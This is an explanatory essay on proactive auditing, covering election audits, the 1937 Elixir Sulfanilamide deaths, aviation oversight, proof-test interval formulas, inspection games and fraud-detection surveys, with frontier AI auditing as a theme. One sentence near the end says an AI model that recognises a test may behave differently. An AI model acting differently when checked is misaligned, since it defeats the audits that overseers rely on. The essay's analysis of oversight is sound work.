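# Proactive auditing: checking high-stakes systems routinely, before anything fails

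## What it means to check a system before it fails

Proactive auditing is the practice of checking a high-stakes system routinely, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. Reactive oversight starts only after a complaint, lawsuit, incident or accident. Proactive auditing is old in some fields. Britain required companies to issue audited accounts to their shareholders in 1844, and the United States has required independent audits of public companies since 1934, according to *Continuous Auditing* (Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018). For artificial intelligence, it is still mostly a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts examine frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, with access to their unpublished information.

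American elections show the difference between the two approaches. After the 2016 presidential election, the Green Party candidate, Jill Stein, raised more than $7 million to pay for recounts in three states. A federal judge rejected the request in Pennsylvania, and Michigan's recount stopped after a few days. Only Wisconsin finished its recount, which confirmed the original result. But many counties there just ran the ballots through the same machines again, which would have repeated any machine error from the first count. This account comes from *Election audits ought to be like an annual checkup* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had itself called for the recounts.

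In a post-election audit, by contrast, officials compare some of the paper ballots with the machines' totals because a statute requires it, whoever won. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, every state except Nebraska now has such a statute, and Nebraska's officials carry out an audit anyway. Nothing suggests that such an audit would have changed the result in 2016, but getting the count checked at all that year took a candidate with several million dollars and a judge who agreed.

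### Methods and moments of checking

In an audit, someone competent to judge the evidence examines it systematically to establish whether a claim is true or a system meets a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's terms, distinguishes auditing from testing, which determines particular characteristics of a thing by a set procedure, and from inspection, in which someone examines the thing itself and judges whether it meets requirements. Monitoring means automatically observing a system while it runs and sending an alert when it leaves set limits.

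An audit, inspection or test can be proactive or reactive. It is a routine check if someone carries it out on a schedule, at random or continuously, without waiting for a suspected fault. A recount also examines evidence thoroughly, but it is reactive because a very close vote or a request from a candidate or voter triggers it, as Verified Voting's *Coordinating Audits and Recounts to Strengthen Election Verification* (2022) explains.

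Monitoring and auditing overlap. In continuous auditing, software examines a company's transactions as they happen or shortly afterwards, and human auditors look only at the ones it flags. Chan and colleagues describe this as "an audit by exception". If the software flags nothing, the auditors assume that the company's controls are working, an assumption that is only as reliable as the software. Chan and colleagues reserve the word "proactive" for systems that vet each transaction before it goes through, as a card company does when it declines a charge. A routine yearly audit of accounts that nobody doubts would not be proactive in their sense.

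People can check a system before approving it for use, while it is in use, or after it fails. Election officials test voting machines before polling day, audit the count afterwards, and investigate if something has visibly gone wrong. Testing beforehand cannot replace checks during use, since errors that arise after the initial test can go unnoticed, as Verified Voting's *Post-Election Audits* points out. The audit counts as a check during use, even though voting has finished, because officials generally have to complete it before they certify the result, while they can still correct a wrong outcome.

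In effect, the US aviation regulator can approve an aircraft on condition that somebody keeps checking it for certain faults. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, recognises a class of scheduled maintenance tasks that become compulsory as part of the approval of an aircraft's design. It also defines a "significant latent failure" as one that would be hazardous or catastrophic if combined with some other specific failure or event.

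Another reason approval does not last is drift, a change in the system's behaviour or the conditions of its use after the check. The remedy, which ISO/IEC calls "surveillance", is to repeat the assessment so that the original statement of conformity stays valid. AI systems can drift quickly, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for both. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit conclusion that was accurate when reached may mislead within days or weeks.

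### The argument in five steps

Each step in the general argument for routine checks depends on a premise that may be true of some systems but not others.

1. Some faults stay hidden. Reliabilityweb's *How would you describe the concept of hidden failure?* gives the example of a boiler that normally runs below 180 pounds per square inch, with a safety valve that should open above 200. The valve has stuck shut, and nobody knows, because the pressure never rises far enough to need it. The premise is that the fault gives no sign in ordinary use but would show itself under a test.

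2. The harm can be large or impossible to undo. Whoever waits for the first accident learns of the fault at the price of that accident. The premise is that this price exceeds the cost of all the checks, including the many that find nothing, and that no later payment makes it good.

3. Those who run a system have reasons not to look. A frontier developer competes on capability and speed, and the same company decides when its own system is too risky to release; Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The premise is that the operator would bear the cost of finding the fault while other people bear much of the cost of missing it. A pilot who looks over her own aeroplane before take-off has no such conflict.

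4. The expectation of a check changes conduct. If a company knows that outsiders will examine its safeguards, it may build better ones. The premise is that people believe the check will come, cannot tell in advance exactly what the examiner will look at, and stand to lose something by failing. Otherwise they may improve only the part on show.

5. A check made every time accuses nobody. The recounts of 2016 brought emergency fundraising and last-minute quarrels over whether they were legitimate, which is why EFF wanted audits to be "an ordinary, non-partisan part of every election". The premise is that a rule or a lottery really does decide what gets checked. If an official picks the targets, the accusation comes back.

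When a system's faults can stay hidden and the harm they cause can be irreversible, early checks are justified, provided that they work and cost less than they save. The operator's conflict of interest affects who should do the checking. Routine checks also improve conduct and can be done without accusing anyone, but the case for checking does not depend on these benefits.

The first premise also limits the argument. Efficient Plant's *Failure Finding*, an article for maintenance engineers, restricts regular checks of this kind to hidden failures, because operators will notice any other failure without help. That seems right. The article also says that only protective devices have hidden failures, which looks too narrow outside a factory. A scanner that miscounts votes is not a protective device, but its failure is hidden because nobody knows the true total beforehand, so a wrong total looks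 just like a right one. There is a serious argument, based on cost, for waiting for complaints, lawsuits and accidents, and it depends largely on the second premise.

### What any audit needs

An audit needs a claim or standard to check against, evidence that the audited party cannot shape, a competent, independent examiner, and a consequence for failing the check. A weakness in any of these lowers the audit's assurance, or how much confidence its conclusion justifies.

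The standard has to be set before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect, as ISO/IEC notes. It also has to be the right standard. In 1937 an American drug company's control laboratory tested the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid medicine and found it satisfactory, although it was a deadly poison.

Elections again give the clearest example of the evidence a check needs. Appel and Stark (2020) hold that an audit of a count means little unless voters have verified their ballots on paper and there is convincing evidence that nobody tampered with the paper before the audit. The federal guidelines for voting systems have a related requirement, which engineers call software independence. A fault in the machine's software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. A machine that keeps only its own electronic record of the votes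 fails this requirement, because a recount can only read the same record again.

An auditor is independent when it is free from pressure by the audited party, above all over pay, selection and access. Checks are usually labelled first party (the organisation checks itself), second party (a customer or another party with a user's interest checks it) or third party (someone with neither connection does). The label depends on who controls the auditor, not who employs them. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists independence as one of its seven principles of auditing. However, Brundage and colleagues observe that AI companies assessing themselves have the access but lack credibility, while outside assessors are often credible but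 have too little access to judge the risk.

Audits also differ in what happens after they find a problem. A certifying body can suspend or withdraw its certificate. In American elections, the response varies considerably by state. In Kentucky, a discrepancy can lead to an investigation that widens until officials find the reason, whereas Georgia's statutes, as MIT Election Lab reports, prescribe no particular response. An audit loses most of its value if nobody has to correct the errors it finds, though the public may still learn of them.

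### Oversight that followed disasters

Governments were often slow to act on this argument, even though it seems simple. Brundage and colleagues remark that in many sectors independent scrutiny "began only after major disasters". The standard example is the regulation of medicines in the United States.

Sulfanilamide was effective against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and in September the company shipped the mixture nationwide as Elixir Sulfanilamide. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and no law required it. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that a few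 simple animal tests would have exposed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals.

The response was about as good as reactive oversight gets. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to the search, and with help from state and local officials they recovered more than 97% of the 240 gallons. The remaining six gallons or so caused all the deaths. The FDA also had legal grounds for the seizures only by luck. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. If the product had been labeled a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to act.

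A bill to replace the old drug law had by then been stalled in Congress for five years. It passed in June 1938 and required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to an FDA history, this was "neither the first nor the last time" that Congress passed a public health bill only after such a disaster. In 1962, the thalidomide disaster in Europe helped a second stalled bill become law.

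Aviation's best-known example fits the pattern less neatly, because the fault in the system was already known. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress passed an act to modernise air traffic control in 1957 and, after two more collisions, another in 1958 to create the Federal Aviation Agency, forerunner of today's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* counts eighty mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 through 1955, though none between two large airliners, and an official report had already warned that the need for better traffic management was critical. About eighteen minutes before the Grand Canyon crash, a controller in Salt Lake City had position reports from both flights. Both pilots gave their altitude as 21,000 feet and expected to reach the same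 line at 10:31. The rules did not require the controller to warn aircraft in uncontrolled airspace, and the controller did not warn them. People already knew what another audit would have told them, but they had no duty to act on it.

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 is at least one partial exception to the rule that disaster comes first. It introduced federal pilot licences, airworthiness certificates for aircraft and official accident investigations, and the aviation industry had asked for it. FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration* explains that industry leaders thought the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Others distrusted government interference or preferred to leave the matter to the states. The first official airworthiness inspection took place on 7 December 1926, less than seven months after the act. The exception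 is partial because the act left a great deal undone, as the collision of 1956 showed, and because the industry had a special reason to want regulation, since people who thought flying was unsafe would not fly. Where customers cannot see the danger, or where it falls on people who are not customers, companies have much less reason to ask for inspectors.

This history is better evidence of when legislatures act than of whether routine checks work. The 1938 law, in particular, introduced approval before use, not repeated checks afterwards.

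### What each kind of evidence can show

How often to check a system is partly a mathematical question. Given how often faults arise and the detection probability (the chance that a single check finds a fault that is present), a model can calculate how many faults will be missed at any check interval (the time between checks). But both inputs must come from outside the model, and if they are wrong, it will produce a precise but wrong number.

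Only observation can settle whether the expectation of inspection changes conduct, and randomised experiments are the best way to find out. Researchers choose at random who gets inspected, so the results aren't skewed by inspectors mostly visiting the worst places. But an experiment covers one industry or region for a limited time, and a catastrophe that happens once in a generation will probably not happen during it. Experiments on AI models have an unusual advantage, because researchers can plant a fault and so know exactly what the auditors ought to find, though a planted fault may not closely resemble one that arose by itself.

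The operating records of elections, airlines and company accounts cover decades of work with real stakes, which no experiment does. But airlines adopted radar and better navigation while they were improving their checks, so a falling accident rate does not by itself show how much the checks contributed. The records also leave out the faults that nobody found, which would be the most useful ones to study.

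A single case can prove that something is possible and show how it happened, but not how common it is. The elixir of 1937 would have failed a simple animal test. But even a very detailed account of the elixir cannot show how many good medicines would have been delayed by requiring such a test, or how much those delays would have harmed the patients waiting for them.

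## How often to check and what a clean result shows

A safety valve that has stuck shut does no harm until the pressure in the boiler rises, so the engineer has to decide how often to test it. Suppose the valve sticks at random, at a low rate of r times a year. The engineer tests it every T years, always finds the fault if there is one, and repairs it at once. A fault is about equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so it stays hidden for T/2 years on average. The valve is therefore stuck about rT/2 of the time. If r is 0.1, or one fault in ten years, yearly tests leave the boiler unprotected about 5% of the time and monthly tests about 0.4%.

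Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive this formula for safety engineers, assuming a constant failure rate and equipment that is as good as new after each test. The formula approximates the average for small values of rT (the exact average for yearly tests is 4.8%). Just before a yearly test, the chance that the valve has stuck is 9.5%. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, point out that a system can therefore meet its safety target on average but miss it shortly before each test.

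An accident happens only if the pressure rises dangerously while the valve is stuck. If the pressure rises that far once in twenty years, there will be about one accident every 400 years with yearly tests and about one every 4,800 years with monthly tests. This calculation holds only if dangerous pressure rises are much rarer than tests. Otherwise, the operator will often discover the stuck valve during a pressure rise.

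Most tests find no fault. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that fails about twice in a million hours and is tested every year. On average, it passes about 56 tests before one finds a fault. A long run of clean tests is therefore to be expected from good equipment and is a poor reason to stop testing.

### Checks that miss faults

Real checks miss some faults. Let d be the probability that a check detects a fault that is present. The first check after a fault arises comes T/2 later on average, and each miss adds another interval T. Since the average number of misses before a detection is 1/d − 1, the mean delay before discovery is T/2 + T(1/d − 1), or T(1/d − 1/2). Raising d from 0.5 to 1 cuts the mean delay from 1.5 intervals to 0.5, the same reduction as checking three times as often.

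This assumes misses are independent, so that every check has a fresh chance of finding a fault that earlier checks missed. Suppose a system has 100 faults and the first check finds 50. If each remaining fault has an even chance of being found in each later check, the second check will find about 25 more, and about six faults will be left after four checks. But if the method finds the same half of the faults every time and cannot detect the other half, the second check and every later one will find nothing, while 50 faults remain. An auditor who finds nothing the second time will probably think the system is clean.

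*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives illustrative figures for a shutdown valve. The operator can test the valve fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With that test alone, the valve is out of action, unnoticed, for 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months, which can reveal just over half of the failures, reduces this to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests could not reduce it below 1.4%, because only the full test can reveal the other failures.

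Even the full test misses some faults. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas in through a special port. The test will not reveal a blockage of the main ports, which real gas would have to pass through. Testing under real conditions could reveal such faults, but it can mean provoking the emergency that the equipment is there to prevent. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, consider it "overly optimistic for many applications" to assume that tests reveal every hidden failure.

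Adding a second auditor helps less than it would if auditors missed faults independently, because they probably miss some of the same ones. With independent misses, two auditors who each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, review experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, hoping the programs would fail on different inputs. Reliability improved, but by much less than independent failures would imply. Some of the teams' errors were similar, and some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same should hold for auditors and well-hidden faults.

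Even when components share only a few of their failures, those failures can cause most of a system's downtime. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system with three sensors, two of which must work. If 10% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three, that cause accounts for about 87% of the time the system is out of action.

### The cheapest interval

Frequent checks cost money and infrequent ones leave faults in place for longer. Let c be the cost of a check and h the expected harm from a year with an undetected fault. For the boiler, h would be the yearly chance of a dangerous rise in pressure times the loss from an explosion: one in twenty times $20 million, say, or $1 million. Perfect checks every T years cost c/T a year, and the expected harm is hrT/2 a year. Shortening the interval raises the first amount and lowers the second, and the total is smallest where the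 two are equal:

T = √(2c/(rh))

With c at $10,000, h at $1 million and r at 0.1, the cheapest interval is about 5.4 months.

| Interval | Checks per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $120,000 | $4,000 | $124,000 |
| 5.4 months | $22,400 | $22,400 | $44,700 |
| 1 year | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 years | $5,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |

Because the formula takes a square root, the interval is fairly insensitive to errors in the estimated harm. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the interval should be half as long, but keeping the old interval raises the combined cost of checks and harm by only a quarter. With T(1/d − 1/2) in place of T/2, a check that finds every fault is worth up to three times the price of one that finds half of them, provided the cheaper check misses faults at random. If it consistently misses certain kinds of fault,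 the better check may be worth far more.

The failure rate can change over a system's life. A model by Barlow and colleagues, which Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe as the most famous of its kind, allows any pattern of failure. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* simplifies the problem by treating checks as a continuous flow whose intensity can change. When harm is proportional to the time a fault goes undetected, the best checking frequency is proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If faults are four times as likely in the month after a software update, the operator should check twice as often during that month.

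### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having a certain fault before a check. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the check has a 90% chance of detecting the fault, but only to about 5% if the check has a 50% chance of detecting it. If the check cannot detect this kind of fault, the chance stays at 10%, though the certificate may read the same in all three cases.

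Auditors often draw a random sample of cases and count the failures. If all n samples are clean, the "rule of three" gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 clean samples, that limit is about 1%. The rule works because, if the true rate is p, all n samples will be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who may otherwise read a complication rate of zero as proof that an operation is safe, and advises using it for samples of more than 30.

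The auditor has to draw the samples at random from the conditions that matter, usually those of real use, and decide beforehand how many to draw. An auditor who wants to stop as soon as the results look good needs a sequential test, which keeps its error rate even when stopped early.

The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not a best estimate. If ten parts of a system each pass 300 tests, adding their 1% limits gives a failure rate of 10% for the whole system, although it is very unlikely that every part is at its limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from whatever else is known about the risk, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This approach seems right for deciding what to do, if the other knowledge is real.

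For very rare catastrophes, the amount of testing needed is impractically large. Littlewood and Strigini cite the usual requirement for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is reasonable, since it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the rule of three, demonstrating it would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the test would take more than three centuries.

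Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After a thousand clean hours, the observer can therefore give even odds on another thousand but can have very little confidence in a million. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after such a test must have been nearly as confident before it.

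Other evidence helps only slightly. If a developer's last ten products all met the standard, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11/12 chance that the next one will, which is far too low. Finding and fixing faults also becomes slower once the worst ones are gone. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so much of the confidence from earlier testing has to be re-established. A mathematical proof can cover cases that no sample would reach, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

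Designers can avoid this problem by building the larger system so that no single component has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance of the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, which is a lot of testing but feasible. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms, which must not share the same weaknesses.

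### When people respond to checks

Companies and their staff, unlike valves, respond to the testing schedule. The economist Gary Becker began *Crime and Punishment* (1968) by observing that societies do not take obedience to the law for granted and spend resources on preventing offences and catching offenders. In the simplest version of the theory, a company obeys a rule if the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it.

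Suppose a company can save $50,000 by skipping a safety procedure and would pay $400,000 if caught. It will comply if the chance of being caught is above 12.5%. If a regulator inspects one company in five each year and each inspection has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance of being caught is only 10%, and the company cheats. If the detection rate rises to 70%, the chance of being caught is 14%, and the company complies. A regulator can therefore deter violations by improving its inspections, without doing more of them.

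A tenfold penalty would have the same effect with far fewer inspections. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and a disaster may cost others much more than the company is worth.

The calculation takes the frequency of inspections as given, but in an inspection game the inspector chooses too. Suppose an inspection costs $10,000 and catching a violation is worth $200,000 to the inspector. If the company always complies, inspections waste money and the inspector stops. The company then cheats, which makes inspections worthwhile again, and once they resume, the company complies again. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The inspector inspects 12.5% of the time (assuming now that an inspection always finds the violation), which makes the company indifferent between cheating and complying. The company cheats 5% of the time, or $10,000 divided by $200,000, which makes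 the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

In this game, a higher penalty does not reduce cheating. It only lets the inspector inspect less often, because the rate of cheating depends on the inspector's payoffs. Cheating stops if the inspector is bound in advance to inspect slightly more than 12.5% of the time, whatever earlier inspections found. This is an argument for requiring routine checks by law. It also explains why these checks are politically vulnerable, since checks that work find almost nothing and somebody will propose cutting them to save money.

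### Random or announced

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that whether inspections should be a surprise depends on how many inspectors there are. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), illustrates this with police on a road. Suppose the road is 100 miles long, each officer can watch one mile, the fine is $200, and speeding is worth $30 a mile to a driver. With 20 officers in secret places, the expected fine is $40 a mile and nobody speeds. With ten officers, it is $20 and everybody speeds everywhere. The police then do better to announce where they are, because drivers will at least slow down on those ten miles.

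Better still, they can announce a stretch of 66 miles and keep their positions within it secret. The expected fine there is just over $30 a mile, which is enough to deter speeding on all 66. Lazear's more general model allows this mix of announcement and secrecy, and the California Highway Patrol did something similar in July 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. An auditor with a small budget could announce which subjects the audit will cover and keep the sample secret. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that concentrating police in random crackdowns can also be part of the best strategy, and find support for this in Belgian traffic data.

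In Lazear's version for taxes, when there are too few auditors to deter cheating, secret audits bring in more money than announced ones because fines exceed the unpaid tax, but people cheat on everything. A tax office that wants revenue may therefore prefer the policy that deters less. Any auditor judged by the number of violations found would have the same incentive.

Deterrence is only one reason to inspect. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who may also want to know a firm's quality for its own sake. That quality changes at random but is more likely to be high if the firm makes an effort. Inspections reveal the quality to the public. The firm faces no fines, but it earns more when its reputation is better.

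If the regulator mainly wants information, inspections should come at fixed intervals, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. If the regulator mainly wants the firm to put in effort, inspections should be random, with the same chance of one at every moment, because a firm that can predict inspections can relax after each one and work only towards the next. With the values from one illustration by Varas and colleagues, and time measured in years, their formulas imply that fixed inspections must come at least every 1.4 years to sustain full effort, while random inspections need to come only every 3.2 years on average.

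When both aims matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After an inspection, a firm is exempt for a set period. When the exemption ends, the regulator either inspects the firm again or moves it into a pool from which it selects firms at random. The policy works only if firms believe the regulator will keep to it. Varas and colleagues suggest that a regulator of many firms can make random checks credible by inspecting a fixed fraction of the firms every period.

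The two models appear to conflict when checking is expensive, since Lazear recommends predictable checks, whereas for Varas and colleagues a high cost favours random ones. They differ because Lazear's police may give up on part of the road, while the regulator in the other model must keep every firm working at all times. If the budget is too small for full compliance, it makes sense to announce what it can cover, but if full compliance is affordable but expensive, unannounced inspections each secure more compliance.

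Whether surprise inspections are best depends on the assumptions. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) considers an employee who may shirk on a long project. Periodic inspections are best if the employee's work mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. Delaying breakdowns is closer to the usual purpose of safety work. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) shows that when firms can report their own violations, the best inspections are predictable and pause while a firm admits that it is not complying.

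### Numbers that have to come from elsewhere

Records of past checks may not supply the inputs that these models need. A sound system would produce a hundred clean checks, but so would a faulty system checked by a method that cannot detect the fault. More checks by the same method will never distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires trying a different method, or planting a known fault and seeing whether the auditors find it.

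For catastrophes, the harm is the least certain input. If two experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a disaster differ by a factor of 100, the cheapest intervals differ by a factor of ten, so one expert will want checks every month and the other every ten months. *Optimum Checking Schedules* proposes that when the probability of failure is unknown, the checker should choose the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost. This is a reasonable way to be cautious, but it still requires an estimate of the harm.

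The deterrence models also assume that companies know roughly how likely they are to be caught and act on that knowledge. A sample represents ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way during the check as outside it. An AI model that recognises a test may behave differently, in which case 3/n is an upper bound on its failure rate during tests but not in ordinary use.

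## The case for waiting for complaints, lawsuits and accidents

Much of everyday life relies on reactive oversight. If a plumber fails to stop a leak, the customer soon notices the wet floor and can complain, refuse to pay or sue. Plumbers know this, so most of them fix the leak even though no inspector checks their work. Routine checks have to do better than this arrangement, which costs almost nothing when the work is sound.

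### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that the US Congress did oversee government agencies, though many political scientists in the early 1980s thought it neglected this duty. In their view, critics had not counted "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies, and steps in when a citizen or group complains. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for misconduct on its own initiative, for example by holding hearings, reading documents or commissioning scientific studies (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2020).

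Legislators have good reasons to prefer complaints to routine audits. Auditors spend most of their time on decisions that turn out to be sound, and legislators bear the cost, whereas people who complain do most of the monitoring at their own expense. Laws are also often vague, so it may be unclear whether an agency has broken one until somebody explains how its decision hurt them. Finally, auditors can examine only a sample of decisions. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 20 of them do serious harm. An audit of 200 random decisions will find, on average, 0.4 of the harmful ones. If half of the victims complain, their complaints will reveal ten.

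Waiting for complaints, lawsuits and accidents can therefore easily beat routine audits at finding individual wrongs. A random sample is useful for estimating how common harmful decisions are. If all 200 decisions in a sample are sound, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful ones below about 1.5%, whereas ten complaints cannot show how many victims stayed silent. Cuellar (2006) proposes systematic audits of samples of officials' discretionary decisions. The alternative is to defer to officials in every case, on the grounds that reviewing all their decisions more strictly would supposedly cost too much.

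An alarm also depends on someone who notices the harm, can report it and is still alive to do so. Voters cannot tell that a scanner has miscounted their ballots. Job applicants screened out by a faulty AI tool may not know that software was involved, which weakens an AI law that relies on complaints. Patients' deaths raised the alarm about the elixir of 1937.

People who do complain have interests of their own. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the alarms in regulation usually come from the winners and losers, such as polluters and people who suffer from the pollution. Both tend to want more extreme policies than Congress or the agency does, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Bawn discusses a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins in which Congress can trust a report if it took effort or money to make, if the source would be penalised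 for lying, or if the source is known to want what Congress wants. In one version of the model, an organised group understands the agency's proposal and has a reputation to protect, while a disorganised group has no reputation at stake and must first work to find out what the proposal would do. Congress will therefore probably get fewer and less reliable reports from disorganised groups, the people who most need an alarm.

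Complaints can even make conduct worse if only one side complains. In 1998, Los Angeles police officers became more accountable to the public, and they responded with what they called "drive and wave". *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) found that arrests fell by 40% relative to crimes, then returned to their original level after accountability fell again in late 2002. For drug offences and prostitution, the fall was almost 50%. Nothing similar happened at the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which policed neighbouring areas. A suspect may complain about an arrest, but hardly anyone complains about an officer who drives past a drug deal. An auditor who reviewed a random sample of shifts could look for both wrongful arrests and failures to act.

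Somebody also has to respond to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that scholars know far less about when individual legislators decide to intervene than about the institutions meant to control agencies.

The evidence on patrols is mixed too. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) suggests that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought, but the effects may be modest. Ban and Hill (2023) found that agencies' improper payments to contractors and clients fell after Congress called an agency's employees to testify about them, but only slightly compared with the usual level. This counts against hearings more than against audits, since a committee that questions officials does not check the payments itself.

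### How frauds come to light

The best evidence for relying on alarms comes from fraud by people against the organisations they work for. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly surveys examiners about such cases. The latest edition of its *Report to the Nations*, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips revealed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13% and external audit only 2%. About twice as many frauds were discovered by accident as by external audit, even though 83% of the organisations had external audits of their financial statements.

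The sample cannot show how well any method of catching fraud works, although the result looks very bad for auditors, some of whom have missed very large frauds. External audits usually have other purposes besides catching fraud, as ACFE notes. Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated in the period, and only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample therefore leaves out frauds that nobody found and frauds that people didn't commit for fear of an audit.

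The second gap could reverse the comparison between tips and audits. Suppose 100 employees of a group of companies would steal if there were no audits, and audits deter 50 of them. Colleagues report 20 of the other 50, auditors find five, and 25 are never caught. In a survey of the detected frauds, tips would account for 80% and audits for 20%, although audits prevented 50 thefts and tips revealed 20. These numbers are invented, but the survey's data don't rule them out.

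ACFE also reports how long the frauds lasted. The median was 12 months for frauds found through tips and for those found by internal audit, eight months for those found by reconciling accounts, and seven for those found by automatic monitoring of transactions. Frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with more than $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years.

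The median fraud lasted eight months and cost $74,000 in organisations that carried out surprise audits, compared with 16 months and $149,000 in those that did not. The difference was smaller for tip hotlines, at 12 months and $100,000 with a hotline compared with 17 months and $150,000 without one. Organisations that carry out surprise audits probably have other good controls too, so the audits may explain only part of the difference.

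Complaints seem to work least well against powerful people. The median fraud by an ordinary employee lasted eight months, while the median fraud by an owner or executive lasted 23 months and cost $475,000. Employees who report their boss risk losing their jobs. Among whistleblowers who told someone directly instead of using a formal channel, 32% went first to their immediate supervisor, more than to anyone else. But managers committed about as many of the frauds in the sample as ordinary employees did. Some employees also have no hotline to use. ACFE found hotlines at 85% of the larger organisations but only 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees.

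### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Victims who sue report the harm and also ask for compensation, which gives companies a reason to be careful in advance. If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, without an official telling it which ones to take. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four conditions that decide whether society should rely on the threat of lawsuits or regulate safety beforehand. Compulsory routine checks are a form of regulation, so the same conditions apply to them.

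A company usually knows its own equipment, and the cost of making it safer, better than a regulator does. A regulator that orders monthly tests for every boiler will order too many for some and too few for others. This is a reason to rely on liability instead. But understanding a risk sometimes takes research that no single company has reason to fund, and a company may prefer not to find out. The maker of the elixir was in the best position to test its safety and did not. Audits can also teach the regulator some of what it doesn't know about the risk.

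Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent accidents it couldn't pay for. Suppose a $100,000 precaution removes a 10% chance of an accident that would do $10 million of harm. The precaution is well worth taking, because it prevents $1 million of expected harm. But a company with assets of $500,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is only $50,000, and it skips the precaution. Liability therefore fails for accidents that cost more than the company is worth, which is where the case for checks is strongest. Compulsory insurance can help, but an insurer that has to pay for boiler explosions, for example, will want to inspect the boilers. The threat of liability then leads to routine checks by a private inspector.

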